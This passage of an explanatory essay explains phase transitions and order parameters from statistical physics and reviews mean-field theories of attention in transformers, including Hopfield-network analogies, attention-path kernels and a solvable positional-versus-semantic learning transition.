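# Order parameters and phase transitions in trained transformers as a route to interpretability

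## Order parameters, phase transitions and the proposal to use them on transformers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models, which continue a text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, and nobody assigns a purpose to any of them. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's outputs from its weights and the values it computes along the way. The aim is an explanation that a person can follow and that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input or the network.

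A piece of iron has too many atoms to track individually, but statistical physicists can predict a good deal about it from its magnetisation and the temperature at which that magnetisation falls to zero. Some researchers propose studying transformers in the same way, by finding a few numbers that summarise a large network and examining the points at which those numbers change abruptly.

### A magnet in one equation

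In a simple model of a magnet, each of N atoms has a magnetic moment, or spin, that can point only up (+1) or down (−1). The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins. It equals 1 when every spin points up and 0 when half point up and half point down.

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, begins with a single spin in a magnetic field of strength h, measured relative to the temperature. It points up with probability e^h / (e^h + e^−h), so its average value is tanh h, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. In a magnet, much of the field on each spin comes from the other spins. These fluctuate, which makes the exact problem hard, and the physicist Pierre Weiss got round the difficulty by replacing them with their average. If there is no outside field, the field on each spin is then proportional to m, and m has to reproduce itself:

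m = tanh(βm)

Here β is the inverse temperature, in units that absorb the strength of the coupling between spins, so a large β means a cold magnet. Physicists call this kind of calculation mean-field theory. It is an approximation for real iron, but it becomes exact as N goes to infinity in the Curie–Weiss model, an idealised magnet in which every spin interacts equally weakly with every other.

One can solve the equation by guessing a value of m, computing the right-hand side and feeding the result back in. At β = 0.9, a first guess of 0.5 gives 0.42, then 0.36, and the values keep shrinking towards m = 0, the only solution. At β = 1.2, the same guess gives 0.54, then 0.57, and settles at about 0.66. At β = 1.5, it settles at about 0.86. By symmetry, −0.66 and −0.86 are also solutions, and a real magnet ends up magnetised in one direction or the other. The value m = 0 still satisfies the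 equation at these lower temperatures, but Kadanoff rules it out as unstable because it has a higher free energy, and a system in equilibrium minimises free energy.

The change comes at exactly β = 1. In *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, Hohm (2026) expands the equation for small m and finds that m ≈ √(3(β − 1)/β³) just above this value. The square root makes m rise steeply from zero, reaching about 0.17 at β = 1.01.

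In this example, m is the order parameter, a single number computed from the whole system. We can tell from its value which qualitative regime the system is in, though some systems need a few such numbers. The inverse temperature β is the control parameter, the quantity we vary to move the system from one regime to the other. The change of regime at β = 1 is a phase transition.

Hohm's derivation also shows where the transition comes from. Very many arrangements of spins have m near 0 and only one has m = 1, which favours disorder, while the energy favours alignment. The probability of a given m is roughly proportional to exp(N·G(m)), with G(m) = s(m) + βm²/2, where s(m) is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, per spin. Below β = 1, the counting term s(m) dominates and G peaks at m = 0. Above β = 1, the energy term βm²/2 is large enough to turn that peak into a dip with a new peak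 on either side. The derivation reduces a system of N spins with 2^N possible states to a curve in one variable, which makes the magnet attractive as a model for explaining other large systems.

### Jumps, kinks and crossovers

At β = 1 the order parameter moves away from zero continuously, but its graph has a kink. This is a second-order, or continuous, transition. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps from one value to another.

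The same magnet shows both kinds of transition, depending on what the experimenter varies. *Statistical Physics* (2013), a short course for engineers, works through the case in which the temperature stays fixed below the critical point while an external field changes. At β = 1.2, m approaches +0.66 as the field weakens to zero from the positive side, and −0.66 as it weakens to zero from the negative side. When the field passes through zero, the magnetisation jumps from one value to the other without taking any value in between. The order of a transition therefore depends on the control parameter as well as the system.

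Textbooks classify phase transitions differently. Hohm calls a transition first-order if the first derivative of the free energy per spin does not exist there, and second-order if the first derivative exists but the second does not. Kadanoff classifies transitions by whether a basic quantity such as the magnetisation jumps, and remarks that continuous transitions are too varied for a numbering scheme to capture. The two classifications agree for the magnet.

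Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) apply these definitions to neural networks in *Phase Transitions in Attention* and stress a practical difference between the two kinds of transition. They picture a landscape over the order parameter, the curve G turned upside down, with the system in its deepest hollow. Before a second-order transition, the hollow flattens and the order parameter fluctuates more and more widely around its old value, which an observer could in principle notice in advance. At a first-order transition, a separate hollow becomes the deepest while the old one remains, so the order parameter need not show any sign of the change beforehand. The old state is also still locally stable, so a system may stay in it after a better one has become available.

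A crossover is a change between regimes that stays smooth however large the system is. The simplest example is a set of spins that do not interact. In an external field h, their average is tanh h, which rises from nearly −1 to nearly 1 over a fairly narrow range of h. The curve is the same for a million spins as for one, though on a coarse plot it can look like a phase transition. The test for telling the two apart is whether the change sharpens as the system grows.

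### Why sharpness needs an infinite system

Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Kadanoff and Hohm both give the argument. Every equilibrium property of a finite magnet follows from a sum with one exponential term for each arrangement of the spins. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and field. A finite sum of such terms is also positive and smooth, so its logarithm, which gives the free energy, is smooth too. The kink or jump that marks a phase transition can therefore appear only if the sum is infinite.

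A finite amount of water still freezes. Hohm explains that a bucket of water holds about 10^25 molecules, and at that size the smooth curve is so steep that no experiment could distinguish it from a break. The formula for the magnet shows how quickly the curve steepens with size. At β = 1.2, a magnetisation near 0.66 is roughly ten times as likely as one near zero if the magnet has 100 spins, and tens of billions of times as likely if it has 1,000. The limit of infinite size is thus a way to locate changes that will be sharp for practical purposes in a large but finite object, but whether a given object is large enough has to be measured.

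Large size does not guarantee a transition either. Hohm solves a chain of spins in which each interacts only with its two neighbours, and finds no transition at any temperature, even in an infinitely long chain. Kadanoff explains that thermal fluctuations always break the alignment somewhere, and in one dimension there is no path around the break. But mean-field theory predicts a transition for the chain. It would also predict one for a small ring of spins, which Kadanoff calls "a grave failure" of the method. A mean-field calculation for a neural network can likewise predict a transition where none exists. Checking the prediction requires simulating or measuring the network at several sizes.

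### What a transformer computes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then adds its result to the vector at each position in the text. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the vector it receives by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To compute the output at one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position it may draw on, which gives a list of scores. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.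 For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the values using these weights, and another learned matrix maps the result back into the residual stream.

The weights for all pairs of positions form the attention matrix, a square table in which each row adds up to one. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head's matrix has a million entries, which makes it an obvious candidate for the kind of summary numbers physicists look for. Lavie and colleagues study a single head on a copying task and describe its whole attention matrix by how strongly it resembles two reference tables, one that spreads the weight evenly over all positions and one that puts all of it on the preceding token.

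An overlap is a number that measures how closely a network's state resembles a given pattern, and the magnetisation is the simplest case. *A walk in the statistical mechanical formulation of neural networks* (2014) treats the Curie–Weiss magnet as a network that stores a single pattern. If that pattern is all spins up, the overlap is the magnetisation, which is the average spin. For any other pattern of +1s and −1s, the overlap is the average product of each spin and the corresponding entry of the pattern. It is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact reverse and close to 0 for an unrelated state. A network that stores several patterns has one overlap for each. When this idea is applied to attention, the columns of the query, key and value matrices serve as the patterns, and the overlaps measure how much of each feature is present in the current state.

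After the last layer, the network produces one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights over a large amount of text so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

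Before the draw, the program usually divides the logits by a number T, the sampling temperature. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 from above, T = 0.5 raises the probability of the top candidate from 0.67 to 0.87, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.51. As T goes to zero, the program always takes the most probable token, a procedure usually called greedy sampling, as in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024). Physicists use the same formula for a magnet at temperature T, but *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) points out that in physics it gives the probability of a complete state of the system, whereas in a language model it gives the probability of one token, given the tokens already there.

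### The proposal and its three claims

In *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks*, Poc-López and Aguilera (2024) use a mean-field calculation to describe a much simplified attention network by a small set of overlaps. They state the proposal in their conclusion, where they write that understanding such order parameters identifies the key features and patterns in a model's predictions. They are more cautious about transitions, writing "We speculate that understanding phase transitions in these key features could provide key insights" for challenges such as alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

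They hedge only the part about transitions. The part about features arguably needs a hedge as well, since the network they simulated had random weights and had never been trained on anything. Its overlaps summarise its dynamics, but it had learned no features for anyone to identify. The proposal therefore remains a programme, and it bundles together three claims:

1. Sufficiency: a few variables are enough to predict what a large attention network does.
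2. Readability: those variables correspond to something that a person can interpret.
3. Explanation: a transition in those variables explains a change in the network's behaviour.

For the magnet all three hold, which may be why they are easy to run together. Each can fail while others stand.

Sufficiency already fails for some magnets. In a spin glass, some pairs of spins favour alignment and others favour opposition, and it may be impossible to satisfy every coupling at once. Hohm illustrates this with a square of four spins whose couplings conflict, so that several arrangements tie for the lowest energy. In a large sample, the low-energy arrangements can be extremely varied, and it is almost impossible to tell from the magnetisation which one the material is in. A trained network also has both positive and negative weights, so one cannot assume that it is more like a simple magnet than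 a spin glass.

A calculation can be exact even if nobody can interpret its variables. The two numbers that Lavie and colleagues use are interpretable, since one measures how far the head pools the whole context and the other how far it copies the previous token. But the researchers chose the task, and the two patterns followed from its symmetry. An overlap with one column of a weight matrix is defined just as precisely, but it may represent a mixture of unrelated things.

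Explanation can fail even where the other two claims hold. When water boils, its density drops abruptly. Density is a single, well-understood variable, and the jump shows exactly when the water boils, but not why. The nineteenth-century physicist Johannes van der Waals partly explained why by noting that molecules attract each other and take up room. Inferring a mechanism from a transition is harder still because, as Kadanoff points out, quite different substances go through transitions of the same form. In suitably scaled variables, one equation describes most simple fluids, and the phase diagram for a magnet looks much like the one for water. This universality justifies studying simplified models, but it also means that the form of a transition is, by itself, poor evidence about the underlying mechanism.

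### Four control parameters

Papers on transformers report transitions along at least four control parameters (the amount of training data, the training step, the sampling temperature and the size of the model), and a result for one parameter can't be substituted for a result for another.

When the control parameter is the amount of data, researchers compare many networks, each trained on a dataset of a different size. Lavie and colleagues do this. Their theory predicts which attention pattern a given amount of data favours, and they treat whether training reaches that pattern as a separate question. This setup is the closest analogue of a magnet in equilibrium, with the amount of data in place of inverse temperature.

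Varying the training step means following one network through time. Most people mean abrupt changes during training when they say that a language model suddenly acquired an ability. But a network is not in equilibrium while it is being trained. It may be late in leaving a state that is no longer the best one, just as a magnet can be late in flipping. A sharp drop in its error could therefore reflect the route that training took, without a corresponding threshold in the data.

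Varying the sampling temperature T changes the text a trained network produces but not its weights, so what the network has learned is the same on both sides of any change. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) calls temperature a standard control parameter and cites work on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that places a transition near T = 0.1. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) finds two points of rapid change, near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5, but concedes that a change in the nearly greedy regime is perhaps better described as a crossover. It finds the same behavior in a toy model that draws each word independently according to its overall frequency. This toy model is the counterpart of non-interacting spins, and researchers disagree about how many of the sharp changes in real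 language models are of this type.

Model size is the most awkward of the four control parameters. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that models of different sizes go from meaningful text to nonsense at the same sampling temperature, and that the nature of this transition changes at about 7 billion parameters (weights). In the magnet, a transition is defined only in the limit of infinite size. A researcher who uses model size as the control parameter therefore has to specify some other quantity that grows without limit, such as the length of the generated text. Published models also come in only a few sizes, so comparing them can show that a change lies between two sizes but little about how abrupt it is.

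## The case that a few computed variables summarise what an attention network predicts

In 2024, two groups of theorists simplified attention networks enough to calculate their output from a set of summary numbers. Poc-López and Aguilera did this for a network with fixed weights that generates one token after another. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, by Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, does this for a network that has learned a task from examples. Both calculations become exact in the limit of infinite size, as does the mean-field equation for the Curie–Weiss magnet.

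### Attention as a Hopfield network

Poc-López and Aguilera start from an older model, the Hopfield network, which is a memory built from units that each take the value +1 or −1. Its designer chooses patterns of +1s and −1s to store and uses them to compute the coupling between every pair of units. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) writes the classic version as W = XᵀX, where each row of X is a stored pattern. To recall a pattern, one starts the network in a damaged copy of it and repeatedly replaces the state q with sign(Wq), so each unit takes the sign of its summed inputs. The updates lower an energy, −½qᵀWq, until the state stops changing. If recall succeeds, the final state is the stored pattern.

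We can follow this process using only the overlaps introduced earlier, without knowing the state of any individual unit. The total input to a unit is the sum of its entries in the stored patterns, each multiplied by the current overlap with that pattern (and by the number of units, which doesn't affect the sign). Suppose the network stores two patterns and the current state has an overlap of 0.6 with the first and 0.1 with the second. Each unit's input is then proportional to ±0.6 ± 0.1, which always has the same sign as the unit's entry in the first pattern, so one update restores that pattern completely.

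Classic Hopfield networks can store only a limited number of patterns. "Modern" Hopfield networks use a different energy function and can store far more, often a number that grows exponentially with the number of units. One of them updates its state by taking the dot product of the state with every stored pattern, passing the results through a softmax, and averaging the patterns with the resulting weights. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) shows that an attention head performs the same update, with the stored patterns as keys and the state as the query. Multiplying the result by the value matrix gives the usual attention formula.

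*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) derives self-attention as a special case of a general modern Hopfield network: the adiabatic limit, in which the network's hidden units settle instantly. Without that limit, the derivation leads to a new type of attention in which layers share attention scores.

The match holds for a single update, and little follows from it about repeated updates. A Hopfield network repeats one update until it settles, while an ordinary transformer applies each layer once, and each layer has different weights. Poc-López and Aguilera study the repetition that comes from generating one token after another. Their network is also an asymmetric Hopfield network. In the classic version, unit i influences unit j as strongly as j influences i, and this symmetry guarantees an energy that falls. Attention lacks this symmetry because it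 has separate matrices for queries, keys, values and outputs, so the network may cycle or wander indefinitely instead of settling.

### Overlaps that determine the next overlaps

In Poc-López and Aguilera's model, a token is a list of N entries, each +1 or −1. The weights are also +1 or −1. Each of the four matrices (query, key, value and output) has one column per feature, and the columns play the role of the stored patterns. The overlap of the token at time t with column a of matrix α is

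m^α_a(t) = (1/N) Σ_i W^α_ia x_i(t)

With three features, this gives twelve overlaps per token, however large N is.

To produce the next token, the head scores each token in the context. The score of the token at position τ is γ Σ_b m^q_b(t) m^k_b(τ), the sum of the products of the newest token's query overlaps and the older token's key overlaps, scaled by a constant γ. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and γ determines how strongly these weights concentrate on the highest-scoring tokens. The head then uses the weights to average the value overlaps, which gives one attention value A_a for each feature.

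With a single feature, γ = 220, a query overlap of 0.5, and two context tokens with key overlaps of 0.2 and 0.1, the exponents are 220 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 22 and 220 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 11. The first token's attention weight is therefore e^11, or about 60,000, times the second's. If the first token has a value overlap of 0.6, the attention value is 0.6 to four decimal places, whatever the second token contains. With γ = 20, the exponents would be 2 and 1, and the weights about 0.73 and 0.27.

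The attention values then set the probabilities for the next token. Every one of the 2^N possible lists counts as a candidate, which is unlike a real language model with its fixed vocabulary, but it makes the mathematics tractable. The probability splits into separate factors, one for each entry, and each entry behaves like the single spin in a magnetic field from the start of Kadanoff's account. Its average value is tanh of the field on it, and that field is β Σ_b W^o_ib A_b. The overlaps of the new token follow:

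m^α_a(t+1) = (1/N) Σ_i W^α_ia tanh(β Σ_b W^o_ib A_b(t))

The overlaps determine the attention values, which determine the next overlaps. In the single-feature example with β = 1.27, the new token's overlap with the output column is tanh(1.27 × 0.6), or about 0.64. If the query column agrees with the output column in two thirds of its entries, their correlation is 1/3, and the new token's query overlap is a third of 0.64, or about 0.21. The next round of attention uses this value.

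The right-hand side still contains a sum over all N entries. But with three features, each entry has one of only eight sign combinations in the output matrix, so the sum reduces to eight cases weighted by the correlations between columns. One can then compute the behaviour of an infinitely large network without specifying any tokens.

Poc-López and Aguilera derive these equations from a generating functional, a sum over all possible histories of the network. Differentiating this sum gives averages. The equations are exact because, given the attention values, the entries of the new token are independent random draws, and an average over N independent draws fluctuates by at most about 1/√N. That is 0.03 for a thousand entries and 0.001 for a million.

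The equation resembles the magnet's m = tanh(βm), which has the same m on both sides, but here the new overlaps can differ from the old ones.

### Cycles, chaos and a long memory

Poc-López and Aguilera iterated these equations for three features and a context of 4 tokens at 4,001 values of β, an inverse sampling temperature. They ran the highest β first and started the other runs from the final context of that run.

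They found three kinds of behaviour, depending on the temperature. The overlaps can be periodic, jumping between a fixed set of points; quasi-periodic, moving around closed curves without ever exactly repeating; or chaotic, never settling into a pattern. The boundaries between these regimes are intricate. The overlaps are quasi-periodic at β = 1.26405, chaotic at 1.266, periodic at 1.27 and chaotic again at 1.28. The first two of these values differ by less than 0.2%.

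Poc-López and Aguilera also report that the network's memory is longer than its context window. A cycle that repeats every four tokens has a frequency of 0.25 cycles per token, and they found strong components at lower frequencies, particularly in the chaotic regime. They conclude that the window does not limit how far back such a network can "remember".

The next token depends only on the last four, but overlaps are real numbers in the infinite network, so four tokens can carry detailed information about where the system is in a long cycle. Similarly, a pendulum's next position depends only on its present position and speed, yet it can swing with a long period. This gives the network memory in one sense, but the simulation does not show that it could retrieve a particular earlier token, which is what most people would mean by memory in a language model.

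The chaotic regimes also limit what the overlaps can predict. In a finite network, the overlaps differ slightly from their calculated values at every step, and chaos amplifies small differences. If a difference of 0.001 doubled with each token, it would be as large as the overlaps after about ten tokens. The equations might still describe how often different overlap values occur over a long text, but they would no longer predict the particular text.

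### What the network of overlaps leaves out

Poc-López and Aguilera set the random, untrained weights by dividing each column into three equal segments and giving every entry in a segment the same random sign. The twelve columns therefore depend on only a few dozen random signs, even though the network is nominally infinite. They picked the random seed by hand, so the simulation shows that such regimes can occur in an attention network but not how common they are. They also told the regimes apart by eye, from plots of the trajectories and their frequencies.

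The model has one-bit tokens and weights, and it lacks a real transformer's residual connections and the feed-forward blocks that follow attention. Poc-López and Aguilera expect these parts to complicate the dynamics. They also believe the method extends beyond one-bit weights, which seems plausible because the derivation relies mostly on averaging over many entries.

This work supports the proposal's claim of sufficiency but provides no evidence for readability. For this network, a few dozen numbers replace an unlimited number of units, provided the number of features stays fixed while N grows (a language model may have very many features). Poc-López and Aguilera suggest that chaotic paths could let a model express a similar structure in different ways, and that a model might switch between structures when several attractors coexist. The simulation cannot test these ideas because its weights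 are random.

### Predictions as a sum over attention paths

Tiberi and colleagues describe a trained multi-layer, multi-head network in terms of attention paths. A path is one choice of head per layer, so a network with L layers of H heads has H^L paths. For example, a network with two layers of two heads has four paths.

The network is a transformer with two simplifications. It has no feed-forward blocks, so its output is linear in the value weights. Each head also computes its attention from the original input, whereas a head in a standard transformer uses the previous layer's output. The network's output is then a sum with one term for each path. In each term, the heads on that path average the input, and the result is combined with a vector of "effective weights", which is the product of the path's value matrices and the final readout.

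Tiberi and colleagues keep the queries and keys fixed, either taking them from a trained network or designing them by hand. For the remaining weights, they take a Bayesian approach and consider every possible setting instead of following a single training run. They give each setting a higher probability the better it fits the training examples and the smaller its weights are, and aim to find the average prediction over all settings.

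The answer has the form of a kernel method. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input is a combination of the training labels in which similar examples count for more. Suppose there are two training examples, labelled +1 and −1, which have similarity 1 to themselves and 0 to each other. A new input has similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. If the network has to fit the training labels exactly, the prediction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Everything therefore depends on the measure of similarity, and for this network it is

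K(x, x′) = (1/H^L) Σ_ππ′ U_ππ′ C_ππ′(x, x′)

Here π and π′ run over all the paths. C_ππ′ is the similarity between x after it passes through path π and x′ after it passes through path π′, and U_ππ′ is the weight the network gives that comparison. The order parameter is the table of these weights, U, which has one number for every pair of paths, whereas the magnet needed only a single number.

Tiberi and colleagues prove that U also has a direct meaning in terms of the learned weights:

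U_ππ′ = (1/N) E[V_π · V_π′]

V_π is the vector of effective weights along path π, N is the width of the network, and E is the average over weight settings. Each diagonal entry of U measures how large the effective weights on one path are, and each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly the weights on two paths are correlated. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the two paths tend to push the output in the same direction, negative if their weights oppose each other, and zero if they are unrelated.

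The theory determines U by minimising a function with an entropy part and an energy part, much as the magnet's behaviour depended on both counting and energy. The entropy part favours a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, in which every path has equal weight and no two paths interact. The energy part favours tables that make the training labels probable, which happens when inputs with the same label count as similar. The energy part is multiplied by α = P/N, the ratio of training examples to width.

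The result therefore depends on which quantities go to infinity. If N grows while the number of examples stays fixed, α goes to zero, the energy part vanishes, and U contains no information about the task. Earlier theories of transformers worked in this infinite-width limit, where the interplay between paths disappears. Tiberi and colleagues let the number of examples grow with the width, so α stays above zero and the paths can specialise.

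### A designed task and a learned one

Tiberi and colleagues first tested the theory on a task with a known solution. Each example is a chain of 30 steps that switches between two hidden states, with probability 0.3 in one class and 0.7 in the other. The network receives a noisy version of the states and has to identify the class. It has two layers of two heads each and is trained on 100 examples.

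One head in each layer is designed to work well, and the other is random. The designed head in the first layer attends to a neighbouring token only if it is in the same state, and the one in the second layer averages over all tokens, so together they count how often the chain stayed in the same state. The path through these two heads alone reaches about 94 per cent accuracy. The three paths that pass through at least one random head score at chance, about 50 per cent.

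At a width of 10, the calculated U gives very little weight to two of these three paths, which would otherwise harm the prediction. It keeps the third and gives it a strong negative correlation with the good path. The third path is useless alone, but it helps to remove noise. A follow-up experiment in the first version of the paper explains why. Tiberi and colleagues suspected that the random head on this path was acting as a rough average over all tokens, so they replaced it with a head that takes an exact average and got essentially the same results. At a width of 1,000, where α is 0.1, U is close to the uninformative table and the harmful paths remain, so the whole network does worse than its good path alone.

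In the second task, the network receives two images from different classes, labelled + and −, followed by a third from one of those classes, which it must label correctly. Tiberi and colleagues trained a network with two layers of four heads each on 528,000 examples built from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. They used ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the error. They then put the trained network's queries and keys into the theory and calculated U from 600 examples.

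This network has sixteen paths, so U has 136 independent entries. In the calculated table, correlations occur mostly between paths that share a first-layer head, and paths through heads 1 and 3 carry more weight than paths through heads 2 and 4. Tiberi and colleagues also computed the table directly from weights trained by gradient descent, and found the same block structure and the same signs. This is probably the most important check in the paper, because gradient descent had changed all the weights, including the queries and keys, and the theory does not describe gradient descent.

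They also sampled weight settings at random according to their probabilities, and the averages agreed well with the theory even at a width of 10. The theory assumes that the width is far larger than the number of entries in U, so one would not expect it to work at that width.

### Pruning a trained network

If U shows which paths matter, it should also show which heads a network can do without. Tiberi and colleagues scored each head by summing the absolute values of the entries of U that involve paths through it. They then removed the lowest-scoring heads from the trained image network one by one, testing the network after each removal without retraining it. The tests included new Omniglot characters and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures that the network had never seen in training.

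| Heads removed (of 8) | Accuracy on Omniglot (%) | Accuracy on FashionMNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8 | 86.6 |
| 1 | 81.8 | 88.2 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 88.9 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 82.3 |

Removing two heads cuts the network's parameters by a quarter and lowers its Omniglot accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Accuracy on the clothing pictures rises, possibly because the two heads had become too specialised in handwritten characters. Removing the third head lowers Omniglot accuracy by a further 8.6 points, so it is clearly different from the first two. In a larger network with eight heads per layer, removing four of the sixteen heads lowers Omniglot accuracy from 86.0 to 82.4 per cent.

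The ranking identified heads that the network could do without, even though the network was trained outside the theory's assumptions. Tiberi and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy lost when each head is removed individually, and found rough agreement. They did not compare the scores with a ranking that takes less computation, such as one based on the size of each head's weights, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on the theory. Finding U for one choice of width and temperature took up to 12 hours on a single graphics processor, while training any of the networks took less than two hours.

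The trained image network supports sufficiency more strongly than the simulation with random weights does, because it has learned a real task. Its eight value matrices hold about 2.1 million weights, and 136 numbers capture how they combine the paths. But U does not summarise the queries and keys, which enter the prediction in full through the similarities C_ππ′, and the theory does not explain how the network learned them. U also grows quickly with the number of layers and heads, because it needs an entry for every pair of paths. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads would have about 9 trillion paths.

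The evidence also partly supports readability. Each entry of U refers to identifiable heads and has a definite meaning, and a person can use it to decide which heads to remove, but not to learn what a head responds to. In the task with hidden states, we know that the good path counts repeated states because Tiberi and colleagues built it to do so. In the image task, we can see from U that first-layer heads 1 and 3 matter, but we would have to examine those heads to find out what they do.

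### Work since 2024

Tiberi and colleagues called learning the queries and keys a very open challenge, and several later papers address it in small models. Lavie and colleagues (2026) let the network learn the attention matrix itself in their copying task. Dohmatob's *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers* (2025) gives an exact mean-field analysis of a softmax attention layer on single-location regression, a toy problem in which one token in the sequence determines the answer.

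*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) follows several heads through training on a problem of this type. Its order parameters are the alignment of each head with each hidden feature in the data and the overlap between each pair of heads. With two heads and two features, there are four alignments and a two-by-two table of overlaps. The training dynamics can be written entirely in terms of these numbers, and the predictions agree very well with simulations. The alignments are easy to interpret because each one measures whether a given head has learned a given feature. However, the researchers know the features in advance because they put them into the data.

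*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained the network first and looked for a summary afterwards. The task was still an artificial one, inferring a linear relationship from examples in the context. Two sets of parameters, ω and μ, could describe the trained heads, some of which contributed positively and others negatively. Models with two and four heads ended up computing nearly the same prediction.

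In *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention*, Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) also find chaotic regimes in a network that applies the same attention layer repeatedly and pushes each token away from the tokens it attends to. With tokens confined to a circle, stronger feedback can take the network from a regular arrangement to an alternation between two states and then to chaos. They tested for chaos by measuring how fast nearby paths separate, which is more reliable than inspecting plots.

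Gao and colleagues' results show that order parameters need to be chosen carefully. One of theirs measures how concentrated the attention is. On the circle, with the sharpness of attention held fixed, it goes to zero as the number of tokens grows, whether the tokens are still, alternating or chaotic, so tracking it alone would miss every change between these behaviours. Gao and colleagues also find that the outcome depends strongly on the starting arrangement, and they caution against equating patterns seen in finite trained transformers with the phases of their infinite model.

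Training can reverse what attention does in an untrained model. In many simplified models with fixed weights, attention pulls the tokens together into clusters as they pass through the layers. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) adds feed-forward blocks with trainable weights, one of the parts missing from both 2024 models. The tokens still cluster in the early layers, but in the final layers the trained blocks can drive them apart again in a direction that reduces the error. A calculation for attention with fixed weights would predict the clustering but not this later separation.

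## Learning to attend by position or by meaning: a worked phase transition

An attention head can weight the tokens in a text by their position, for example by always favouring the preceding token, or by their content. Its queries and keys determine which method it uses. Tiberi and colleagues held these fixed, so their theory could not show how a head comes to use either method. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) solve a model in which only the queries and keys are learned. The values of two overlaps indicate which method the trained head uses, and the theory predicts the amount of data at which the better method changes.

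### A teacher and a student

The model has two attention heads. The teacher has fixed weights and supplies the correct output for every training example, which the student is trained to reproduce. Because the researchers built the teacher, they can compare what the student learned with the right answer.

A "sentence" is a list of tokens, and each token is a list of d independent random numbers. In the case that Cui and colleagues work out in detail, a sentence has two tokens. The teacher replaces each token with a weighted average of both, using the two-by-two attention matrix

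(1 − ω) softmax(x Q⋆Q⋆ᵀ xᵀ / d) + ω A

Here x holds the two tokens, Q⋆ is a fixed list of d random numbers, A is a fixed table of weights, and the mixing parameter ω runs from 0 to 1.

The first term depends on the tokens' content, not their order. A token's projection is its dot product with Q⋆ divided by √d, and the score for two tokens is the product of their projections. In the main experiment, projections are typically about 0.5 in size. If the two tokens have projections of 0.5 and −0.5, each scores 0.25 with itself and −0.25 with the other, so the softmax puts 0.62 of the weight on the token itself. If both projections are 0.5, the weight splits evenly. Cui and colleagues call this semantic attention, though it represents a token's meaning by a single number.

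The second term depends only on position. In the main experiment, A puts 0.6 of the weight on the token itself and 0.4 on the other token. With ω = 0.3, the combined teacher puts 0.62 on the token itself in the first example and 0.53 in the second.

The student is a single attention head with no value matrix, and it uses the same trainable list Q for queries and keys. Its attention matrix is softmax((x + p) QQᵀ (x + p)ᵀ / d), where p is a positional encoding, a fixed vector added to each token to mark its place. The second token's encoding is the negative of the first's. The teacher has no positional encodings, but the student must use its own to imitate A.

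Training adjusts Q to minimise the squared error on n training sentences, plus a small penalty on large weights. The control parameter is the sample complexity α = n/d, the ratio of training sentences to embedding dimension. For example, α = 1.5 means 1,500 sentences when d = 1,000.

The two order parameters are overlaps of the trained weights Q̂:

m = Q̂·p₁ / d and θ = σ² Q̂·Q⋆ / d

Here p₁ is the first token's encoding and σ² is the variance of the token entries. A head that has learned to use position has a large m, and one that has learned which features of the content the teacher uses has a large θ.

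### From a thousand weights to a few numbers

The student also uses Q to compute a projection of each token with its encoding. The projection is a sum of d small random contributions, so for large d it follows a bell curve. The encoding shifts the projection's average to +m for the first token and −m for the second. The overall size of Q sets its variance, q, and θ is its covariance with the teacher's projection of the same token. Since the attention weights depend only on the projections, two students with the same m, θ and q make the same average error on new sentences, even if their individual weights in Q differ.

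It is harder to find which m, θ and q result from training. The student's weights have been fitted to the training sentences, so we can no longer treat those sentences as random and independent of the weights. Cui and colleagues handle this much as Weiss handled the neighbours of a spin. We can understand their equations by considering a single training sentence. The rest of the data determines the distribution of the projections its tokens would have if the sentence were left out of training. Including the sentence pulls those projections towards values that reproduce the teacher's output, and a further number, V, limits how far they can move. Finding the new projections is a small minimisation problem with one unknown per token. Averaging the pull over all possible sentences and multiplying by α gives new values of m, θ, q and V, which must match the values assumed at the start. As with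 m = tanh(βm), we solve the equations by iterating until the values stop changing. The equations contain the ratio α but not the dimension d itself.

Cui and colleagues checked how large d has to be by training students at ten sizes from d = 10 to d = 500, with 30 runs at each size and α fixed at 1.5. As d grew, the measured overlaps scattered less and clustered around separate values for the two kinds of solution described below.

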